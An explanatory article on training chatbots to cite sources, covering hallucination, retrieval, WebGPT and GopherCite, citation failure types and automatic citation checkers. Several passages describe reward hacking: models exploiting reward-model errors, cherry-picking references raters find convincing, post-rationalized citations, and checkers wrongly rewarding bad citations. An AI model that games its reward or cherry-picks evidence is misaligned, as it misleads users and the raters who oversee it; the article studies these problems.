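# Training chatbots to cite their sources: does it make their answers more reliable?

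## What citing sources is meant to achieve

A chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how text continues, can answer almost any question in fluent prose, but some of its statements are false and read just like the true ones. Since 2021, AI laboratories have trained chatbots to attach sources to their answers, usually as numbered footnotes or links. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, describes a model trained to search the web and collect quotations for its answers. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, presents GopherCite, which backs each answer with a verbatim quotation. Both projects aim at grounding, which means tying an answer's statements to documents that the system retrieved or the user supplied. Developers expect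 that a claim tied to a document will be right more often, and that a reader who doubts it can check it against that document.

### Why fluent answers can be false

Researchers call plausible but false statements by a language model hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model at the time, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn.

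General patterns in language don't reveal a person's birthday. During pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict the text in a training corpus, the model learns that a sentence about a birthday ends in a date. But the date itself is arbitrary, and unless it appeared in the corpus often enough for the model to learn it, the model has no basis for choosing it over the 364 wrong ones.

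Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. They consider the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors, with a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can be used for this task by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at the sorting, less some correction terms. Those terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, if 20% of the facts appear exactly once in the corpus, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them, even if the corpus contains no errors.

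The bound applies to models that have just finished pretraining. Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" (abstention), and a crude system that answered only from a fixed list and otherwise declined would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess when they are unsure because of how they are tested. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns none, guessing can't lower the score, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose that tests deduct t/(1−t) points for a mistake and state t in the instructions. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

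### What retrieval adds

Retrieval supplies the missing fact. Before the model answers, the system searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the text it finds to the model's input, next to the question. If that text includes the right page, the model can read the birthday there instead of recalling it. Retrieval also lets the model answer questions about events after its training data ends. Menick and colleagues give the example of asking which country won the most medals at the last Winter Olympics.

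A chatbot that can search for sources can still go wrong in several ways. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test that rewards guessing still does so when the search finds nothing. The retrieved page also competes with what the model learned in training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account in which pairings that are frequent in the training data pull a model towards a familiar answer even when the evidence in the prompt favours another. The model may also not search at all. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of chatbot answers about mental health, every request came with a search tool, but OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini used it in only 50.3% of 380 requests. In the rest, it wrote answers that averaged more than 1,300 characters and cited no sources.

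### Training on human preferences

A model given documents in its input may still contradict or go beyond them, or fail to cite them. To teach models to follow and cite their documents, developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to raise a score that predicts which answers people prefer.

It starts with comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a single number, r. In the version that Nakano and colleagues used, the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted probability:

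P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. In the last stage, optimization, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only estimates human judgment, and a chatbot trained too hard to raise its score ends up exploiting the model's errors. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point. Another method skips this extra training. The chatbot writes, say, 64 answers to one question, and the system shows the one with the highest score.

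The reward in this procedure reflects what raters preferred, and raters can go only by what they can see and judge in the time they have. No step checks the answers against the facts. If a false answer about tax law reads as well as a true one, both get the same reward, so training does not favour the true one.

### What the citation is supposed to fix

Nakano and colleagues gave three reasons for making their model collect references. The first is that raters can give more accurate feedback, because judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and judging the truth of one may take an expert an afternoon. The second is that the feedback is less noisy. Developers can write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, so raters agree more often and developers need fewer comparisons. This is a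 separate gain from accuracy, since raters can agree and all be wrong. The third is transparency, since anyone can inspect the pages the model visited and users can follow up the sources.

Citations are meant to help both the raters who judge a chatbot's answers during training and the people who later read them. Raters can tell whether a source supports a claim more easily than whether the claim is true, so the reward should track accuracy more closely than if they saw only the answer. A model trained on that reward should learn to stick to its evidence and leave out claims it can't support. Some errors will remain, but readers should be able to catch them by checking the cited sources.

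Each link in this chain depends on an assumption that the training does not guarantee. The rater's link depends on support being a good proxy for truth. Menick and colleagues tried to ensure this by telling raters to count an answer as supported only if the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true, and not to count it if they knew it was false. Even so, when someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that mentions the company's slogan, and the answer was marked "supported".

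Training a model to cite sources will make it keep to the evidence only if doing so is the easiest way to earn the reward. Nakano and colleagues doubted that this was true of their own system. They wrote that their procedure gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't reflect a fair reading of the evidence.

Citations can't help readers catch errors if nobody opens the sources, and they may do harm. The same paper warned that footnotes make answers look more authoritative and could lead people to rely on them too much. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot without citations gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and its wary users catch half of the errors, so they accept 10 wrong answers. If citations cut the errors to 10 but users stop checking, they still accept 10 wrong answers.

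### Four questions about one footnote

"Is the citation good?" can mean at least four things. Suppose a chatbot writes "The Harwick footbridge opened in 1931 [1]", and the footnote leads to a page on the town council's website. (The bridge, the town and the page are inventions.)

The cited source may not exist. Perhaps the council never published such a page, and the model generated a plausible title and web address in the same way it generates a plausible birthday. Readers can detect this kind of error, called a fabricated reference, by clicking the link.

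A cited page can exist and still not support the claim. Suppose a chatbot says that the bridge opened in 1931, and the page it cites reports that work began in 1931 and that the mayor opened the bridge in 1934. The link works, and the page is about the right bridge and mentions 1931, so only someone who reads the sentence will notice that it doesn't support the claim.

Suppose a chatbot says that a bridge opened in 1931 and cites a council web page that gives the same date. The model may have learned the date in training and picked the page afterwards because it contains the right words. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They count a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally affected the claim.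 A reader can't tell whether the model used the page, because the sentence and the footnote look the same either way. If the date came from training, a reader who trusts it because the council is a careful publisher is relying on the wrong source. When the model has learned a wrong date, it may cite a page for it just as readily.

Finally, a claim can be false even if the model took it directly from a source that exists and supports it. The council's web page may say the bridge opened in 1931 because the editor copied that year from the foundation stone, when the bridge actually opened in 1934.

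The order of these questions is only for convenience, and the truth of a claim does not depend on the answers to the others. The bridge may have opened in 1931 even if the cited page is fabricated. Each property therefore has to be measured separately. Inconsistent terms in the literature make the properties harder to distinguish. For example, Wallat and colleagues use the "correctness" of a citation to mean whether the source supports the claim, regardless of whether the claim is true.

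### Where the citation comes from

Which of these failures can occur depends on how the system produced the footnote. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers and distinguishes between citing from memory, studied in 25 of them, and citing external documents, studied in 126 (some study both). In 58% of those 126 papers, the system retrieves documents before answering, and in 18% it looks for sources after writing the answer. In most of the rest, the user supplies the document.

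A model that cites from memory has no document to consult, only what it retained from training. It can fail in all four ways, but its characteristic failure is fabricating references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early count by Walters and Wilder, which found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated, often with real authors' names on nonexistent titles. Newer models still fabricate references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model, when no web search was available. The figure for the five models that first came out in 2026 was 35.3%. Only two of the 26 models ever declined to answer. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest fabrication rate and answered about half the time.

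The theory of hallucination predicts that models will fabricate obscure references more often than well-known ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent things that recur in its training data, as references to well-known books and articles do. The results of *GhostCite* (2026), a test of 13 models, are consistent with this prediction. The models returned famous titles intact from run to run but were more prone to fabricate obscure ones, and the fabrication rate rose from 27.61% for publications from 2000 to 98.75% for those from 2025.

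Training with search tools may make citing from memory worse. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families with their predecessors, all without internet access. The newer models cite far more, and in every pair the newer model gives more invented references per response. The paper's untested conjecture is that reinforcement learning with a search engine taught the models to cite routinely, and that they still do so without one.

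When the system retrieves documents before the model answers, it can number them and accept only those numbers as citations. This nearly guarantees that a cited source exists. Wallat and colleagues gave Cohere's model Command-R+ five documents per question and never saw it cite any others. But a source that exists may not support the claim, the model may not have used it to write the answer, and the claim may still be false. Commercial products are also less strict than this design. In the logs behind *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), only 93.8% of the links that GPT-4.1 cited came from its search results.

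A system can also write the answer first and then search for passages that agree with it. These sources are normally real, and they may support the answer well because the system can search for each claim separately. But the system didn't use them to write the answer, because it found them afterward. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. Searching for agreement also tends to find it, so a popular misconception can get a citation as easily as a fact.

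Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly on a small model with 8 billion parameters. Two expert annotators from a university library found every claim backed by its source in 78% of the answers cited afterwards, compared with 69% of those cited during writing, even though the sources added afterwards had played no part in writing the answers. They also found fabricated or out-of-collection sources in 37% and 41% of the answers respectively. These high figures are averages that include methods without retrieval. Retrieval mattered more than timing. When the model cited as it wrote, retrieval raised its score for matching the reference citations on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, from 27% to 77%.

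## Training with human raters who check the evidence

WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, both search before they answer. Their developers trained them on the judgments of people who saw the evidence next to the answer. Both systems are now outdated, but the two teams measured their training stages separately, so their results show how much reinforcement learning contributed and how much came from generating many answers and keeping the best one.

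### How WebGPT gathers quotations

Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser. At each step, the model receives a written summary of its situation, including the question, the part of the page in view and its past actions. It replies with one command: send a query to Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage, or stop. Then it gets a new summary, which is its only memory of the earlier steps.

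When the model issues the quote command, the software looks for the quoted words on the current page. If it finds them, it stores them with the page's title and domain; otherwise it stores nothing. Browsing ends when the model stops, uses up its actions (100 in the final tests) or reaches a limit on the total length of its quotations. The model is then given only the question and the stored quotations, and writes its answer.

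Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. To stop the model from copying existing answers, the software hid Reddit and Quora from the search results and blanked out any page that contained ten consecutive words from the question or its reference answer.

GPT-3 could not use this browser without further training, because its training data had not included the commands. So contractors answered questions in a similar browser while the software recorded what they did. Nakano and colleagues collected 6,209 of these demonstrations, each taking about 15 minutes, and trained GPT-3 to predict the contractor's next command. This method, called behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised training on examples of people doing the task.

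A model that imitates people is unlikely to get much better than they are, so in the next stage contractors compared pairs of answers that models had written to the same question. They made 21,548 comparisons, each taking about ten minutes. The comparisons and demonstrations together took roughly 5,000 hours, and five people produced about half of the data.

In the full procedure for comparing two answers, raters read the first answer and its quotations, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well the evidence supported each claim. They then did the same for the second answer and chose the more useful one. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, and raters did not have to do any research of their own. When choosing, they were to give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, ahead of whether it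 answered the question at all.

Very little of the raters' detailed assessment reached the model, because the training used only their final choice between two answers, reduced to better, worse or equal. An answer that lost because of one unsupported sentence was treated the same as one that lost because it rambled. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the final choice in nine comparisons out of ten. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the detailed ratings, but this didn't make it noticeably more accurate. The final choices were also noisy, with two raters agreeing on 73% of comparisons, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement.

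### From verdicts to a reward

The preference formula given earlier turns the gap between two scores into P, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. To train the reward model, Nakano and colleagues adjusted it to make a quantity called the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

L = −[y · ln P + (1 − y) · ln(1 − P)]

Here y is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. If A scores one point higher than B, P is 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. For a tie, the loss is 0.81. It would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if both answers had the same score, so training on ties brings the scores closer together. The team trained on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 to test the result.

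The chatbot can then be tuned to raise its score. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely while limiting how far the model can move in a single update. The reward for one complete run of browsing and answering was, in essence:

R = r − β · Σ ln(p / p₀)

The first term, r, is the reward model's score for the answer. In the second term, p is the probability that the model now gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, and p₀ is the probability that the behaviour-cloned model gives to the same token. The sum is over all the tokens in the answer. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the whole second term is called a KL penalty.

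If the model writes as it did before, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so there is no penalty. If tuning has doubled the probability of each of 20 tokens, the logarithms sum to about 14. Nakano and colleagues set β to 0.02, so the penalty is 0.28 points, and the change is a net gain only if it raises the score by more than that. The penalty keeps the chatbot's answers similar to those the reward model learned from.

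Best-of-n selection generates n answers and shows only the highest-scoring one. WebGPT browses the web separately for each answer, so with n = 64 each question takes 64 times as much computation as a single answer would, plus the scoring.

### How WebGPT's answers compared with people's

The best WebGPT system combined the largest behaviour-cloned model (175 billion parameters) with best-of-64 selection and used no reinforcement learning. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. A model that only imitated the demonstrators should not exceed 50%, so this result suggests that the system learned something from the comparisons that it could not have learned from the demonstrations.

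Raters preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, Nakano and colleagues removed all citations from the model's answers, so impressive-looking footnotes can't explain the result. They also hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions. The 69% is still rather weak evidence. Raters could often tell the two kinds of answer apart by style, some Reddit answers relied on links that raters were told not to open, and people on that forum want original, simplified explanations, which was not what the raters were judging. For reasons like these, the team put more weight on the 56%.

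Raters chose the more useful answer overall, so neither percentage measures accuracy. On factual accuracy alone, the model did about as well as the demonstrators.

### GopherCite's exact quotes

GopherCite, built by Menick and colleagues, sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search instead of giving the model a browser. The model reads long passages from the resulting pages, then writes a claim, the title of one source and one quotation from it, separated by special markers.

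The claim comes first, and a language model writes from left to right. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of two parts:

P(claim, quote | question, documents) = P(claim | question, documents) × P(quote | claim, question, documents)

The model generates its claim first and then selects a quotation to match. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that their training rewards quotations that agree with the claim but does not guarantee that the claim is based on the quotation.

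The system can ensure that the quotation is genuine. A language model writes by scoring every token in its vocabulary and drawing the next one according to those scores. GopherCite can use any token while writing a claim. Once it opens a quotation, the software allows only tokens that continue a passage in the documents word for word or end the quotation. This is called constrained decoding. If the council's page on the imaginary Harwick footbridge contains the words "the mayor opened the bridge in 1934", then after quoting "the mayor opened the bridge in", the model can write "1934" or end the quotation, but it can't write "1931". It could still write 1931 in the claim, because the constraint doesn't check whether the quotation supports the claim.

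After a short round of supervised training, the model copied quotations exactly about 75% of the time even without the constraint. The constrained version was an incomplete prototype, so the team also penalized malformed, misattributed or inexact quotations during reinforcement learning.

### Plausible and supported

GopherCite was also trained without human demonstrations. Menick and colleagues prompted Gopher with a few examples of answers with quotations, used it to generate tens of thousands more, and had people pick out the good ones. They used about 5,000 of these for supervised training. The new model then generated the next batch of answers for people to rate, and the team went through this cycle six times.

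Raters answered two yes-or-no questions about each response. It was "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. A response could meet one standard but not the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, because it didn't explain why.

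Raters then chose the better of two responses, and if only one passed both tests, they had to prefer it. This rule ties the reward more closely to the evidence than WebGPT's overall verdict did. The team also screened raters strictly. In the first round, only 24 of 100 candidates reached the required 85% agreement with the researchers' own ratings, and the pool eventually grew to 113 people.

The reward model, built from a smaller Gopher model with 7 billion parameters, learned from 33,242 pairs of responses. The team created 5,817 of these pairs automatically, without raters, from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, for instance by setting a claim with its real evidence against the same claim with random sentences. The reward model had to predict which response people prefer and whether a response was both supported and plausible. Its training loss was the average of the losses on these two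 tasks.

The reward model was given only the question and the response, including the chosen quotation, not the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as the raters and users. But if the next sentence on the page contradicts the quotation, neither the rater nor the reward model can detect this, and the chatbot can receive a full reward for a misleading quotation.

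### What reinforcement learning added and what selection added

GopherCite's main measure is the percentage of questions for which most raters found the answer both supported and plausible. The questions came from ELI5 and Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions with short answers in Wikipedia. The margins are 90% confidence intervals.

| GopherCite version | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
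|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, one answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised training, best of 64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% ± 6.7 | 66.9% ± 7.0 |

With a single answer per question, reinforcement learning added about ten points on both datasets. On Natural Questions, that amounts to 12 more good answers out of 115, a gap that would be borderline statistically significant if the two results were independent samples. The effect is modest but probably real, since a similar gain appeared on ELI5, and people preferred WebGPT's answers after reinforcement learning to those of the behaviour-cloned model 58% of the time.

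Selection improved the answers much more. Choosing the best of 64 answers from the supervised model added almost 30 points on Natural Questions and more than 21 on ELI5, far outside the margins of error. For WebGPT, people preferred the best of 64 to a single answer 68% of the time. That is a lead of 0.75 reward points under the preference formula, compared with 0.32 for reinforcement learning.

It's unclear whether reinforcement learning still helped once selection was in place. On Natural Questions, the tuned model did worse than the supervised one by six questions. On ELI5, it did better by 11 questions, even with 16 answers to choose from instead of 64. Both gaps could be due to chance. Menick and colleagues report that the tuned model was ahead on ELI5 at every number of answers they tried, which is some evidence of a real gain, although these results all come from the same questions.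 For WebGPT, combining reinforcement learning with selection was hardly better than selection alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection beat reinforcement learning, even though both optimise the same score. Selection spends more computation on each question because it makes more attempts. The web is unpredictable, and a system that makes 64 attempts can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which were useful. Selection also has almost no settings to tune, whereas reinforcement learning has many. Finally, the reward model was trained mostly on answers from behaviour-cloned models, with or without selection, so the model tuned by reinforcement learning had more opportunity to exploit its errors.

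Some arithmetic supports this last reason. Selecting one of 64 answers can make any particular answer at most 64 times as likely, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. The team stopped training the largest model when its KL divergence from the original model had reached about 12, so a typical run of browsing and answering had become about 160,000 times as likely (e¹² ≈ 163,000). By then, the model had moved a long way from the answers used to train the reward model.

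Menick and colleagues propose two explanations for GopherCite. One is that tuning made the model's answers more alike, so there was less to gain from choosing among them. The other is that reinforcement learning used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, which would explain why the tuned model did better on ELI5 but not on Natural Questions.

Selection helps partly because the model reads more. GopherCite retrieves up to ten pages and cycles through them, writing each attempt from a single page, so choosing among the answers also means choosing among the sources. Even with 64 attempts, though, GopherCite reached only 80%. If attempts succeeded or failed independently and the reward model never made mistakes, a model that is right half the time would need just seven attempts to get above 99%. Either nearly all the attempts at some questions failed, or the reward model often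 chose the wrong answer.

GopherCite's best score on Natural Questions is close to the 83.5% that raters gave to the dataset's own answers and evidence, which people had written and selected, but it might not do as well on other questions. To compare it fairly with people, Menick and colleagues kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, and they note that such questions are better posed and easier to answer with evidence. They also chose to use 64 and 16 attempts because those numbers gave the best scores in their own tests, which may slightly inflate the results.

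### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also use the reward model's score to decline to answer. It picks its best answer as usual, but returns "I don't know" if the score is below a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer questions get answered. Menick and colleagues found that it also improved the quality of the answers given, and that the reward score worked better for this than the probability the chatbot assigned to its answer.

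When GopherCite answered only about 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. At these rates, if it answered all of 100 questions from Natural Questions, users would receive 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it answered only the 70 with the highest scores, they would receive about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so the system would hold back about 13 bad answers and 17 good ones. On 100 ELI5 questions, users would receive about 56 good answers and 14 bad ones instead of 67 good and 33 bad, so it would hold back about 19 bad answers and 11 good ones.

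Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does. If one bad answer cancels out one good one, abstaining gives a slightly worse score (good answers minus bad ones) on Natural Questions, 56 instead of 60, and a better one on ELI5, 42 instead of 34. If a bad answer does twice as much harm, abstaining is better on both. A developer can adjust the threshold to suit the use without retraining the model.

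GopherCite's 90% score is based on about 80 answers (70% of 115 questions), of which about eight were bad, so a handful of different ratings would change it noticeably. Menick and colleagues point out that the score is higher than that of the human answers, but the people who wrote those had to answer every question, and nobody tested how well they would do if they could decline the hard ones.

The threshold also depends on how the reward model measures quality. A low score means that raters would probably reject the answer, so the method filters out weak quotations and off-topic replies. However, a false claim with a convincing quotation can still score above the threshold.

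### What later systems have kept

The browser is the most obvious part of this earlier work still in use. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a model that learned to search, click and scroll through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, much as WebGPT did. It can also read files and run code. The product writes long reports, and OpenAI advertised that every report would have clear citations.

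Developers have also kept the order of training, with imitation first and reinforcement learning second. In the best-documented example, *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an open research system with only 8 billion parameters in these two stages. Its average score on four tests of long answers rose from 31.9 to 53.9 after imitation and to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. When the team skipped imitation, reinforcement learning still helped a great deal, but the system did worse than one first trained on even 5% of the imitation examples. The StepFun team's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes the same order, preceded by an extra stage of training on planning, searching and report writing.

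However, people no longer supply the examples. WebGPT used 6,209 human demonstrations, but Shao and colleagues had GPT-5 produce about 16,000 complete runs of searching and answering. They discarded runs with the wrong format and, for questions with short answers, runs that reached the wrong answer. GopherCite's supervised training had also started with examples generated by a model, but people decided which ones were good enough to keep.

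WebGPT and GopherCite showed raters the exact words meant to support a claim, and DR Tulu still cites individual passages. But Shao and colleagues observe that commercial systems typically give only a link to the page. A reader who wants to check a claim then has to search the page for the relevant sentence, a step GopherCite's quotations were designed to save.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a scientist cited at a given point in a text. It also uses a KL penalty, and it also guarantees that sources exist, because the model may only name a paper that it has retrieved from an academic index. For each passage the model makes eight attempts, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and DR Tulu uses a variant of it. Like best-of-n selection, GRPO compares several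 attempts at the same question, but it does so during training, so the model doesn't have to generate 64 answers to give the user one.

The biggest change is the use of automated checks and model judges in place of human raters. *ATTRICITE* rewards the model for finding the paper that the scientist cited. OpenAI had a model grade its deep research system's answers against known answers or rubrics (lists of criteria for a particular question). Shao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, with rubrics that another model wrote and kept revising during training. Some developers have a model check the citations too. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge model compares each claim with its cited sources and rates the support on a three-point scale. WebGPT's contractors did nearly the same thing by hand, taking ten minutes per comparison.

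## Automatic citation checkers and the rewards built on them

A citation checker automates the work that WebGPT's contractors did by hand. It first splits the answer into claims, either at sentence boundaries or by having a language model list them. It then fetches the text cited for each claim and has a model judge whether the text supports the claim.

That model may be an entailment model, which developers train on labeled pairs of texts solely to judge whether the first implies the second. Or it may be a language-model judge, a general chatbot prompted to do the same task. A judge is slower and costs more, but it can also grade partial support and explain its verdict.

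A checker's score depends on how it splits up the answer. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Harwick footbridge opened in 1934 and cost £4,000", and cites a page that gives only the date. A checker that works sentence by sentence scores this 0 because the page doesn't support the whole sentence. A checker that lists claims finds two, and the page supports one of them.

### Citation recall and citation precision

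In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), Gao, Yen and colleagues built a test called ALCE and defined two measures for it that researchers still use. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts both to sources that aren't only text. ALCE has 3,000 questions, which systems answer from a large collection of 100-word passages, marking their citations with numbers in brackets. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model called TRUE checks the citations. The function φ(text, sentence) equals 1 if TRUE classifies the text as implying the sentence, and 0 if it doesn't.

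Citation recall measures whether sentences have the support they need. A sentence scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and

φ(all its cited passages joined together, sentence) = 1

and otherwise it scores 0. An answer's recall is the average over its sentences. Every sentence counts, because Gao and colleagues found that nearly all the sentences in these answers made claims that called for a source.

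Citation precision measures whether each citation helps support its sentence. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not imply the sentence by itself and the sentence's other cited passages together still do. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant.

Suppose an answer reads: "The bridge opened in 1934 and cost £4,000 [1][2][3]. It replaced a ferry." Page 1 gives the date, page 2 gives the cost, and page 3 describes the river. Together the pages imply the first sentence, so its recall is 1. The second sentence cites nothing and scores 0, which makes the answer's recall 0.5. Page 3 doesn't imply the first sentence, and pages 1 and 2 imply it without page 3, so [3] is irrelevant. Removing page 1 or page 2 would leave the date or the cost unsupported, so [1] and [2] both count, and precision is 2/3. If two pages had each given both facts,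 ALCE would have counted both. Gao and colleagues allow this on purpose because people often cite several sources for an important claim.

With five retrieved passages in its prompt, GPT-3.5 reached a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5% on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. On ELI5, the Reddit questions that WebGPT also used, it reached only 51.1% and 50.0%. When Gao and colleagues had the model answer from memory and then attached the closest-matching passage to each sentence, whether or not the passage supported it, recall on ASQA fell to 26.7%. Saxena and colleagues had found that citing afterwards worked slightly better than citing while writing, so how a system searches for sources probably matters a good deal.

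ALCE scores correctness separately from citation quality, and more correct answers can have worse citations. On ELI5, GPT-3.5 covered 18.6% of the reference claims when it answered from memory and 12.0% when it answered from retrieved passages, but its citations were far worse when it answered from memory.

Precision also depends heavily on the exact scoring rule. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports scores for the same systems under ALCE's rule and a revised one. Precision is 9 to 33 points higher under the revised rule, while recall rises by less than five points. The ranking also changes. Of seven systems prompted with a few examples, GPT-3.5 comes last under ALCE's rule with 39.5% and fourth under the revised rule with 72.3%. "Citation precision" scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

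### How often the checker agrees with people

Gao and colleagues asked people to make the same judgments as the automatic checker, TRUE. TRUE agreed with them on 85.1% of the recall judgments and 77.6% of the precision judgments. Some of this agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would give and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

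Partial support explains some of the gap on precision. Suppose a sentence gives the date and cost of the bridge and cites page 1, which has both, and page 4, which has only the date. TRUE returns only yes or no, and page 4 doesn't imply the whole sentence, so ALCE marks it as irrelevant. The human raters could answer "partially supports", and the citation then counted towards precision.

Errors of this size hardly affect a system's average score. On the ASQA answers that people also rated, GPT-3.5's recall was 75.3% when scored by TRUE and 74.7% when scored by the raters. On ELI5, the figures were 52.8% and 50.8%. TRUE must have wrongly accepted about as many citations as it wrongly rejected, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

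The checker's errors no longer cancel out when a system uses it to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall according to TRUE, an automatic checker. On ASQA, this raised recall by 8.6 points as measured by TRUE, but by only 4.6 points as judged by people. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 points by TRUE's measure and 8.9 by people's. An answer can score highest because its citations are good or because TRUE wrongly accepted them, so selecting by score improved the citations but by less than TRUE's scores suggested. Training against a checker favours both kinds of answer over thousands of steps, instead of in a single choice among four.

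### The right case and the wrong page

An average agreement rate also doesn't show which citations are hard to judge. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested this with more recent models on legal citations, which often name the exact page of a court decision. He took about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs and treated them as valid. He then made invalid versions by replacing the cited case with an unrelated one, replacing it with another case cited nearby in the same opinion, or changing only the page number. Each model read the citing paragraph and the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation named no page, then answered yes or no and gave a reason.

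Across fourteen configurations of thirteen models, the judges caught 93–100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The table gives the results on court opinions for four of the judges. The last two columns give the results after Verma added stricter instructions to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation merely because the topic matched.

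| Judge | Unrelated case caught | Nearby case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations rejected | Wrong page caught, strict | Valid citations rejected, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

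Suppose 10 of 100 citations point to the wrong page. At these rates, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would catch about six of the 10 errors but also reject about 12 of the 90 valid citations, so two thirds of its rejections would be false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 would raise only about four false alarms but would miss six of the 10 errors.

The wrong-page results are probably more relevant to chatbots. A retrieval system picks passages because they are on topic, so a bad citation will usually lead to a passage about the right subject that doesn't contain the claim. If a judge accepts that passage during training, the chatbot gets the full reward for a bad citation.

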